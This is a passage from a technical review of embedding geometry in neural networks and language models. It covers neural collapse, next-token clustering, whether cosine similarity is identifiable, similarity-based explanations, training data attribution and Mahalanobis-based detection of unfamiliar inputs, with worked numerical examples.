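Larger models predict better anyway, so these relations could be side effects of size. To test this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule and even spread over a sphere each accounted for 49% of the variation in held-out loss, and alignment of the head for 32%. Spread within classes accounted for only 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485. That is weak evidence, because with seven measures tested, one could easily fall just below 0.05 by chance.

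The measure of spread also has a flaw. For two tokens with class means μ₁ and μ₂ and within-class variances σ₁² and σ₂², it is

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴).

Doubling every embedding multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though only the scale of the clusters has changed. Wu and Papyan report that the class means got longer in wider models and with more training, which may account for some of the apparent tightening.

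### Larger pretrained models

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this kind, apparently with the same extra factor, produced a false trend with model size in Abrahao's earlier work. The paper instead divides the total variance of the embeddings into percentages, which don't depend on the embeddings' length.

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text, at the layer before the last. The method first groups contexts by their next token, and then groups the tokens into ten categories by clustering their class means. These are five of the models:

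| Model | Within one next token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose class means lie almost along a single line. The percentages did not consistently rise or fall with model size, and they hardly changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000. For Kornblith and colleagues' cross-entropy networks, the comparable figure was about 65%, with embeddings scaled to length one.

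The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters. No one appears to have published such measurements for larger models, so it is unknown whether the same percentages hold for today's most capable models.

Some spread is unavoidable. Suppose "he" and "she" are equally common in a text, and the model gives 90% to one and 10% to the other depending on the context. The logit of "he" must then be 2.2 higher than that of "she" in half of the contexts and 2.2 lower in the rest, which is impossible if the contexts share an embedding. For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves that

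spread ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²,

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their average, q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R is the largest allowed distance between their weight vectors. In the example, q is 0.5 and I is 0.37, so with R = 1 the spread must be at least 1.5. The true minimum is 2.2², or about 4.8, so the bound is valid but loose.

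This explains why contexts for "he" must differ from contexts for "she", but not why contexts for "he" differ so much from each other. Abrahao interprets this larger share as stored information about the context, but found no relation between its size and I. One likely reason the share is larger is that contexts with the same next token can call for very different predictions. A comma may follow both "Once upon a time" and "She bought apples", but the other tokens that could follow are different.

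### Grouping by possible continuations

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, therefore label each context with the set of all tokens that follow it in the training data. They use the unconstrained features model, which treats the embedding of each distinct context as a free variable. They prove that as the penalties on size shrink to zero, the embeddings of contexts with the same set of next tokens converge to the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ.

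Here is an example with a vocabulary of four tokens and three contexts:

| Context | dog | cat | ball | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The boy fed the" | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B: "The girl fed the" | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| C: "The boy chased the" | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

A and B have the same possible continuations, while A and C have the same most likely one. Let the head's weight vectors be (1, 1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1, −1) for "cat", (−1, 1, −1) for "ball" and (−1, −1, 1) for "ran", which is a simplex arrangement. The following embeddings then give the possible tokens in each context the right relative frequencies for any value of r:

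- A: (r, 0.55, 0.55)
- B: (r, −0.55, −0.55)
- C: (0.55, r, 0.55)

For A, the logits of "dog" and "cat" are r + 1.1 and r − 1.1. Their difference is 2.2, which makes "dog" about nine times as likely as "cat". The logits of "ball" and "ran" are both −r. Any probability on these two tokens increases the cross-entropy loss, so training keeps increasing r, while the difference between "dog" and "cat" has to stay at 2.2.

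| r | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | Probability wasted on impossible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.06 | practically 0 |

When r is 1, A is much closer to C, which has the same most likely next token. When r reaches 5, A is much closer to B, which has the same set of possible tokens. A's nearest neighbour therefore depends on how far training has gone. In the limit, A's cosine is 1 with B and 0 with C, as the theory of Zhao and colleagues predicts for these three contexts.

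The embeddings of contexts that precede "dog" form two groups at right angles to each other. A collapse measure based on single next tokens, like Wu and Papyan's, would therefore show a large spread within the class "dog" even in a perfectly trained model.

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on about 3,050 short examples from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The cosines between context embeddings closely resembled the predicted ones. For example, contexts ending in "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar embeddings, because mostly the same words can follow both. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 complete stories showed the same pattern.

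The proof needs at least as many dimensions as tokens and a loss at its lowest possible value, and large language models are far from these conditions. In the proof, a token that appears once after a context also counts as much as one that appears a thousand times, so rare continuations and typing errors in a large corpus could change the predicted groups. Frequencies probably matter more when training stops early, as they do in the example when r is small.

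### From shared continuations to semantic directions

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, ask how broader categories such as "animal" or "verb" could arise from training on next-token prediction. They build a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, entering 1 where the token follows the context and 0 elsewhere. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting table into patterns, each with a strength called its singular value.

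For the three contexts above, the centred columns are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) for both A and B, and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for C. The strongest pattern separates "dog" and "cat" from "ball" and "ran", and its singular value is √2 because A and B share it. The other pattern separates "dog" and "ball" from "cat" and "ran", and has a singular value of 1.

The earlier theory implies that the embeddings of a fully trained model approximately follow these patterns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis add that the model learns the strong patterns first. They prove that, with squared error and small starting values, the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the second pattern in the example would take about 1.4 times as long to appear as the first. They have not proved this for cross-entropy.

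In an experiment with cross-entropy loss, a two-layer transformer learned to complete sentences like "The organism that lives in water is" with the name of an animal or plant. By epoch 20, the model could distinguish contexts that fit any animal from those that fit any plant. It learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

They then applied the decomposition to 10,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens each from TinyStories and another 10,000 from Wikipedia. Single patterns usually had no clear meaning. But when they grouped tokens by whether each was positive or negative on the five to seven strongest patterns, some of the groups consisted of past-tense verbs, proper names, months or numbers. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's weight vectors. This evidence is less rigorous than the cosine comparisons, because they judged the groups by looking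 at the most typical words in each.

The same principle seems to apply to the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. *Probability Signature* (2025) reports that tokens with similar next-token distributions have similar input vectors.

### Clusters without shared continuations

Grouping contexts by their continuations requires that they occur more than once. Short contexts do, but a passage of several hundred words is almost always unique, so the training data contain only one continuation for it. If every context has a single continuation, the theory reduces to ordinary neural collapse. The embeddings of contexts that precede "dog" should then be as far from those of contexts that precede "cat" as from those of contexts that precede "Tuesday".

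Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this in *Structure Before Collapse* with three artificial languages in which every input is unique and has one label. In the simplest language, each input contains an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The label combines the colour and shape, as in RED_CIRCLE, so there are eight labels. The loss treats RED_CIRCLE as no more similar to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

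Researchers trained transformers of various sizes for 10,000 epochs and compared the similarities between embeddings against two predictions. One was based on how many attributes two inputs share, and the other only on whether the inputs have the same label.

| Language | Inputs | Labels | Epoch at which they show clear grouping by attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 800 | 8 | 30 |
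| Sentences with a fixed word order | 10,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Sentences with a nested structure | 2,000 | 16 | 200 |

In all three languages, the embeddings first grouped inputs by shared attributes, so that red circles were closer to red squares than to blue stars. In some models of the first language, the correlation with this prediction was close to 1. The grouping then weakened, and the embeddings moved toward an arrangement that depended only on the labels. The same rise and fall appeared among pairs of inputs with different labels, so the early grouping wasn't just a result of each label forming its own cluster.

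The encoder is the likely cause, as with the subclasses in image classifiers, because red circles and red squares share some input tokens. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model that sums one vector per input token and scales the result to length one. They proved that the first training step favours grouping by attributes if the starting values are suitable, but that the lowest loss requires the simplex. Without the scaling, the model kept grouping by attributes until the end of training.

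Attributes also remained faintly visible at the end of training in the third language, especially in narrow models.

In real language models, the separation between token categories can partly recover after an early decline. Abrahao followed the Pythia models through training and found that the share of variance between token categories rose suddenly at steps 32 to 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. These categories come from clustering the class means, so they aren't directly comparable to colours and shapes. Language models also see most of their training text at most a few times, and it is still unknown whether the sequence from the artificial languages occurs when every example is new.

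### What it means when two hidden states are close

Two contexts with different meanings can have similar final hidden states because the model expects similar tokens next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, give the example of a sentence about a company merger that ends in "the deal was" and one about a hospital patient that ends in "the procedure was". Words like "done", "complete" and "successful" fit both, so training may place the two embeddings close together.

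Contexts with similar meanings can also have different next words. "The boy fed the" and "The dog was fed by the" can begin two descriptions of the same event, but the next word is "dog" in the first and "boy" in the second. Cross-entropy loss therefore favors separating their embeddings at the last layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well hidden states represent longer passages. They cut long documents in two at a random point, averaged the hidden states of each part, and checked whether the first part's nearest match was the second part of the same document. Hidden states did best in the earliest layers, then got much worse and only partly recovered. Value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes between tokens, improved with depth and did better than hidden states in the deeper layers. So the deeper layers did contain the information needed to match the passages,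 but distances between averaged hidden states reflected it poorly.

In earlier layers, embeddings are often close simply because they come from the same word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours in the early and middle layers were other occurrences of the same word. By the final layers, the share had fallen to between 20% and 40% in texts with a varied vocabulary, still far above chance.

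Before interpreting similar hidden states as similar meanings, it helps to check whether the contexts end in the same word and whether the model predicts similar next tokens for them. The second check takes little extra compute because the model already computes those probabilities. If the predictions are nearly the same, training would produce similar last-layer states anyway, so the similarity is weak evidence that the model represents the two contexts as having the same meaning.

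## Does cosine similarity between these embeddings have a definite meaning?

The cosine between two embeddings is a definite number for a given network, but the network's predictions do not determine it. Another network can make identical predictions with completely different cosines. Training narrows the possible cosines, but in an ordinary classifier it does not always determine them uniquely.

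### Equal predictions, different cosines

Let M be any invertible matrix. If we replace every embedding h with Mh and every weight vector w_c with (M⁻¹)ᵀw_c, the logits stay the same, because

((M⁻¹)ᵀ w_c) · (M h) = w_c · h.

Distances and cosines usually change, unless M only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. The table applies two choices of M to the four points from the first section. One, diag(10, 0.1), multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The other is a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first.

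| | Original | diag(10, 0.1) | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A embeddings | (1, 10), (1, −10) | (10, 1), (10, −1) | (11, 10), (−9, −10) |
| Head weights for class A | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (5, −5) |
| Logit of the correct class | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine within class A | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Nearest-neighbour label agreement | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The shear keeps linearly separable classes separable, as every invertible linear map does, but it changes even the collapse measure of Papyan and colleagues. That measure is sure to stay the same under such maps only if the class means differ in every direction of the space, which requires more classes than dimensions.

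Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted a matrix before the head of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and the matrix's inverse into the head. This left every prediction unchanged but changed the cosines between embeddings by 0.05 on average. About eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The changes grew with the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest, and at a ratio of 20, 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain chose the matrices, so the experiment does not measure how much cosines differ between ordinary training runs.

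### Arbitrary cosines in linear models

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that some training objectives leave the cosines completely open. Their models are linear. A table X records which users chose which items, and training looks for matrices A and B such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings. They compare two objectives:

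‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective penalises only the product ABᵀ. Multiplying A by a diagonal matrix D and B by D⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, so every invertible D gives an equally good solution, but the cosines between embeddings depend on D. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. The second objective penalises A and B separately, much as weight decay does. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which preserve cosines.

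The proof that cosines can be arbitrary therefore applies to linear factorisation with squared error and a penalty on the product of the factors, not to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where each layer may have a different kind of regularisation, but they do not prove this.

The four points show how separate penalties on the embeddings and weight vectors can make the cosines definite. Suppose we hold the logits at 5 and −5 and penalise the squared lengths of all embeddings and weight vectors equally. The penalty is lowest when the first coordinate of each embedding is ±1.88 and the second is 0, so the cosine between embeddings of the same class is 1. The unconstrained features model also has separate penalties, which is why it predicts definite cosines.

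### Normalising during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training without normalisation. Requiring every embedding to have length one throughout training rules out most stretched versions, because stretching changes the lengths. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then also rank neighbours identically, since ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)).

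The proof that no diagonal stretch can keep all the embeddings at length one has a gap, because stretching one axis can offset shrinking another. For example, the embeddings (±0.71, ±0.71) all keep length one under diag(1.22, 0.71), but the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5. The claim holds if the embeddings point in enough different directions. A large and varied dataset normally meets this condition, but a few classes whose embeddings have each collapsed to a single point may not.

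Reizinger and colleagues study networks that learn a separate label for each training example. They prove that, under their assumptions about how the data are generated, unit-length embeddings match the true factors behind the data up to a rotation or reflection, so the cosines between embeddings equal those between the factors. If neither the embeddings nor the weight vectors have a fixed length, the embeddings match the factors only up to a linear map, which may not preserve cosines.

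Normalising after training does not help, because cosine already divides by length. The pairs (1, ±10) and (10, ±1) keep their cosines of −0.98 and 0.98. Bouhsine accepts this, and also that batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay can each affect the scales in a deep network. The defence does not apply to an ordinary classifier, because it does not constrain the length of its embeddings.

### Measures that survive every linear map

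Cain recommends using measures that no invertible map can change, or fixing the coordinates by a rule such as whitening. Whitening multiplies the embeddings by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the embeddings of two networks differ only by an invertible linear map, centring and whitening both sets gives the same cosines.

But a cosine with a definite meaning may still not be useful. Whitening turns the four points into (±1, ±1), where the cosine between the two points in each class is 0. More generally, the means of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions, while whitening gives all p directions equal variance. At most (C − 1)/p of the variance can then lie between classes, which is 0.4% for ten classes and 2,048 dimensions. Even if training has shrunk every class almost to a point, whitening magnifies the remaining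 noise until it accounts for most of the distance between embeddings.

There is also a case for keeping the original scales. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier argument by Kornblith and others that similarity measures should ignore only rotations and reflections. One reason is that rotating a network's embeddings doesn't change how gradient descent trains it, but stretching them does. If we apply diag(10, 0.1), take a gradient step on an embedding and then undo the stretch, the step is 100 times shorter in the first coordinate and 100 times longer in the second than it would be without the stretch.

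Cain is right that an ordinary classifier's predictions do not determine the cosine similarities between its embeddings. But training is not equally likely to produce every network that makes the same predictions, so the similarities can still carry information about class, as they did in Boudiaf and colleagues' retrieval tests. Only a test on the network in question can show whether they do, since the predictions do not guarantee it.

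### What narrows the choice in practice

If the encoder ends in a ReLU, it can't produce the embeddings that most matrices would give, because mixing coordinates would usually make some of them negative. It can still rescale individual coordinates, since max(0, sz) = s · max(0, z) for any positive s.

Weight decay limits this stretching. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have length a and its outgoing weights have length b. Multiplying the first by s and dividing the second by s leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the penalty proportional to

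s²a² + b²/s².

The weight decay penalty is lowest when the weights that produce a coordinate and the classifier weights that multiply it have the same length. If those lengths are 1 and 4, for instance, doubling the first and halving the second makes both 2 and leaves the logits unchanged. Weight decay therefore pushes each coordinate towards one scale, although training may stop before reaching it. Dropout on the embedding does not, because setting a coordinate to zero has the same effect on the logits whatever its scale.

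Even with weight decay, normalisation layers can leave the scales of the embedding coordinates undetermined. Batch normalisation gives each coordinate a fixed variance across a batch, then multiplies it by a learned gain. Many training recipes exempt gains from weight decay. If such a layer comes just before the head, the weight decay penalty keeps falling as the gains grow and the head's weights shrink, so the final scales depend on the optimizer and the length of training.

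Many language models also have a normalisation layer with gains just before the head. The cosines between hidden states can differ before and after the gains are applied, so anyone comparing these states should report which they used.

The optimizer also matters, even when its effect does not show in the training loss, as in the two runs described earlier that differed only in momentum.

### Do networks with the same outputs have the same embeddings?

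Identifiability theory is the study of how much of a model its outputs determine. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two networks with enough classes give the same probabilities for every input, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map.

Without biases, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of classes j and k is (w_j − w_k) · h(x). This number must be the same in both networks. For embeddings of p numbers, p such differences give the equations

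Lᵀ h(x) = L′ᵀ h′(x),

where the columns of L and L′ are differences between weight vectors. If both matrices are invertible, h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ h(x), with the same matrix for every input.

The proof requires at least p + 1 classes, where p is the number of embedding dimensions. GPT-2 meets this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not, because it has 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions. With too few classes, equal outputs determine only the part of the embedding that affects the differences between logits, and the rest can differ in any way. Even where the theorem applies, the embeddings of two networks with equal outputs can still differ in the way that changes cosines. Two such networks support the same linear probes but can have different nearest neighbours.

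Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds linear maps that make two sets of embeddings agree as closely as possible, and a score of 1 means that the embeddings are linear maps of each other. The models' embeddings agreed more closely at the last layer than at the three earlier layers tested.

Real networks almost never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs may not guarantee that their embeddings are close to linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two networks, a standard measure of how much their probabilities differ, can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly related. They rearrange the class clusters and then lengthen the weight vectors, which makes both networks confident in the same classes, so the rearrangement hardly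 affects the probabilities. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the weight vectors grew from length 3 to 18, but the CCA score stayed near 0.

A similar rearrangement appeared in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. In one network the trucks were between the cars and the ships, and in the other they were between the cars and the horses. The CCA score was 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the networks' outputs were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also force each of the ten classes to have particular neighbours, whereas in a simplex arrangement, swapping two classes is a reflection that leaves every cosine between class means unchanged.

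Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that close logits do give a guarantee. If d² is the average squared distance between the two networks' centred logits, then

CCA score ≥ 1 − d² / (p v),

where v is the p-th largest variance of the logits, taken over independent directions. Logits are stricter than KL divergence about unlikely classes. Whether a network gives a wrong class a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion barely affects the divergence, but it changes that class's logit by about 14 relative to the correct one.

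They tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On CIFAR-100, students that matched the teacher's probabilities reached 48.0% accuracy and a CCA score of 0.52, while students that matched its logits reached 49.3% and 0.76. On synthetic bird images, linear probes on the probability-matching students identified attributes such as crest colour barely better than chance, although the teacher's embeddings contained them. Probes on the logit-matching students did much better.

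### Why the mean has to be subtracted

Adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't have to change the predictions either, because the head's biases can cancel the shift. The distances between embeddings stay the same, but their cosines change because they depend on where the origin is.

Raw cosines cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the simplex value, −0.11 for ten classes, can appear only after subtracting the global mean from the embeddings.

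Suppose ten classes have a global mean of length 3. The class means form a simplex at distance 1 from it, in directions at right angles to it, and each example lies at distance 1 from its class mean in a random direction. With many dimensions, the average values are roughly:

| | Raw embeddings | After subtracting the global mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a class | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Cosine between classes | 0.81 | −0.06 |
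| Class separation index R² | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, a raw cosine of 0.81 is typical of embeddings from two different classes, even though it seems high. Subtracting the mean does not change R² here, because R² compares two average distances and the subtraction increases both by the same factor.

The head's weight vectors need centring too. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* analyses a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient. When the embeddings are fixed in a simplex arrangement, the weight vectors acquire a large shared component that does not affect the predictions. For ten classes, the limit in the proof implies a raw cosine of 0.6 between any two weight vectors. Subtracting their average brings it to −0.11, the simplex value.

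The global mean also depends on the sample. If 90% of the images show dogs, the mean lies close to the dog embeddings, and subtracting it removes most of what they have in common. Averaging the class means with equal weight avoids this when labels are available.

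## What can nearest neighbours and clusters tell an analyst about a model?

Nearest neighbours and clusters show which inputs a network places close together, but they rarely show why it made a particular decision. Training groups inputs by class, so neighbours with the same label mainly show that the network learned its labels. Differences within a class can be more informative, provided the analyst rules out simpler explanations.

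Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", and an analyst looks up the ten most similar training images to find out why. All ten show cats. The network may have recognised ears and whiskers, or the sofas that most of the training cats were lying on. Cross-entropy would group the cats in both cases. A wrong label can look just as well supported, because a dog that the network confidently calls a cat usually has an embedding near the cats.

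### Three tests of similarity as an explanation

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, tested measures of similarity that could support an explanation like "this is a cat because it resembles these training images of cats". They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on six datasets of images, text and tables. For 500 test examples at a time, they found the most similar training example and applied three tests:

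- Model randomisation: a measure should rank the training examples differently in a trained network and an untrained one. Otherwise the ranking reflects the inputs and not what the network learned.
- Identical class: the most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- Identical subclass: they merged the classes at random into two and trained a new model on the merged labels. The most similar training example should belong to the same original class.

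Some of the measures compare inputs or embeddings, and others compare gradients, which describe how a training step on each example would change the model's parameters. Gradient cosine is the cosine between two such gradients. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would rise if the training set lacked a given example.

The table shows how often each measure passed the class and subclass tests. Some of the published averages include logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers, so the fourth column averages the published results for the seven neural networks alone.

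| Measure | Same class | Same subclass | Same subclass, networks only | Model randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64% | Failed |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% | 63% | Passed |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | 74% | Failed |
| Inner product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% | 29% | Failed |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% | 21% (six networks) | Passed |
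| Gradient cosine | 99.6% | 75.3% | 72% | Passed |

Cosine similarity in the last layer identified the class well, but identified the subclass no better than raw inputs did. The contrast was sharpest for MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. When it trained on all ten classes, almost every nearest neighbour had the right class. When it trained on two merged classes, only 32% of nearest neighbours had the right original class, compared with 29% for raw pixels and 20% for random guessing among the five original classes in a merged class. A neighbour search can miss subclass information that other methods can recover from such embeddings, as in the earlier experiment with five merged labels.

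The cosine over all hidden layers did much better on subclasses, but on MNIST its rankings in the trained and untrained networks had a correlation of 0.78, so much of the similarity it found was evidently present before training. But the line between passing and failing is not sharp, since the last-layer cosine passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets.

Inner products did badly because they depend on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Suppose the test example's gradient has length 1. A training example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 with the test gradient gets an inner product of 0.95. Another whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 gets 2, so it ranks as more relevant. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long gradients kept ranking as the most relevant, whatever the test example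 was. Influence functions had the same problem.

### Why gradient cosine finds the right class

The class label is part of the gradient. As an earlier section showed, an example's gradient for the head's weight vector w_c is its embedding h times the error p_c − 1[c = y]. Let r be the list of these errors for all classes. Without biases, the cosine between two examples' head gradients is then

cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′).

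Hanawa and colleagues derive this formula for logistic regression on raw inputs. A classifier head is a logistic regression on embeddings, so the formula also applies to it.

Suppose a network gives a test image the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and so predicts class 1. Taking that prediction as the label, its errors are (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). One training image belongs to class 1 and has the errors (−0.10, 0.04, 0.06), and another belongs to class 2 and has the errors (0.10, −0.15, 0.05). If both have a cosine of 0.9 with the test image's embedding, the results are:

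| Training image | Cosine of embeddings | Cosine of errors | Cosine of head gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Class 2 | 0.9 | −0.84 | −0.75 |

The errors of two examples from the same class always have a positive cosine, because each example's list of errors is negative only at the correct class. The near-perfect score on the class test is therefore partly a result of the measure itself, which already uses the label that the test checks.

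The subclass test had only two merged classes. With two classes, the errors always have the form (−a, a) or (a, −a), so their cosine is 1 within a class and −1 between classes. The head's gradient therefore ranks the training examples of a class exactly as the last-layer cosine does. Consistent with this, Hanawa and colleagues also found that the error term alone did no better than chance on subclasses. Only the gradients of earlier layers can improve on this ranking within a merged class, which may be why the all-layer cosine did well on this test.

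### Which training examples influenced an output?

Searching by similarity for the training data that influenced an output takes little compute, but a similar example may not have influenced it. If the training set contains 50 near-copies of a sentence, all 50 will be close to a query about it, yet removing any one of them would change almost nothing because 49 remain. If the network already gives an example's correct class a probability of 0.999, its errors on that example are tiny, so another training step on it would hardly change the head, however close its embedding is to the query's.

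The direct test is to retrain the model on different subsets of the data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, did this with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They checked how well each method predicted which subsets would give a lower loss on a test example. The score is a rank correlation multiplied by 100. FLAN is a collection of language tasks, and SafeRLHF contains responses that carry the label "safe" or "unsafe":

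| Method | Average over four datasets | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of last-layer hidden states | 3.9 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| Similarity in a general text-embedding model | 7.7 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| Overlap of words, weighted by rarity | 10.0 | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| Best gradient method | 18.5 | 19.8 | 26.8 |
| Embedding trained to predict influence | 26.2 | 21.1 | 46.1 |

Hidden states did worse than counting shared words. Sun and colleagues produced the embedding in the bottom row by training the general text-embedding model in the second row on the results of about 10,000 fine-tuning runs. Distances in an embedding can therefore predict influence if someone trains the embedding for that purpose, but next-token prediction alone did not produce such distances here. Even the best average leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained.

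*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models on subsets of the training data, so their comparison shows that the two kinds of method disagree but not which is right.

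They also looked at individual neighbourhoods, where refusals of unsafe requests often appeared beside statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. For hidden states, one possible reason is that these responses use similar phrases, because embeddings trained on next-token prediction tend to group contexts by what can follow them.

*GUDA* (2026) reports a similar limitation for image generators. Average similarity in the embeddings of CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, could be used to rank groups of training images about as well as other methods, but it was usually worse for identifying the most important group.

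Analysts have often chosen similarity over gradients because gradients required too much computation and storage. That reason is weaker now that *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Similarity remains useful for finding text or images that resemble an output, as long as the analyst does not present them as the cause of that output.

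### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems use distance to the class means to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. This relies on each known class occupying a small region, so that an embedding outside all of these regions probably comes from something new.

The usual distance is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square for class c is

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the class mean and Σ_W is the within-class scatter matrix. It gives less weight to directions in which classes normally vary. If the variance within classes is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second.

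*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a second signal based on neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, a familiar input is at distance 0 from its own class mean and at the same distance K from the other C − 1 means, so the variance of its squared Euclidean distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². An embedding at the centre of the simplex is equally far from every mean, so its variance is 0. The score is higher when the nearest mean is close and the distances vary more across classes.

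They tested it on a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers that had learned ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC in percent. This is the probability that a familiar image looks more familiar to the detector than an unfamiliar one, so 50 is chance. Softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Same, with embeddings scaled to length one | Same, with variance added |
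|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar to ImageNet) | 70.8 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| NINCO (similar to ImageNet) | 78.8 | 78.0 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| iNaturalist | 87.7 | 84.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Textures | 82.6 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 83.9 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 93.3 |

The plain distance did no better on average than softmax confidence, and most of the improvement came from scaling the embeddings to length one. The variance term added little and reached only 59.9 on its own. It helped least in the transformer with 768 dimensions, which has too few dimensions to arrange 1,000 classes as a simplex.

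Even the best version often failed to reject images similar to the training classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 76% of SSB-Hard images.

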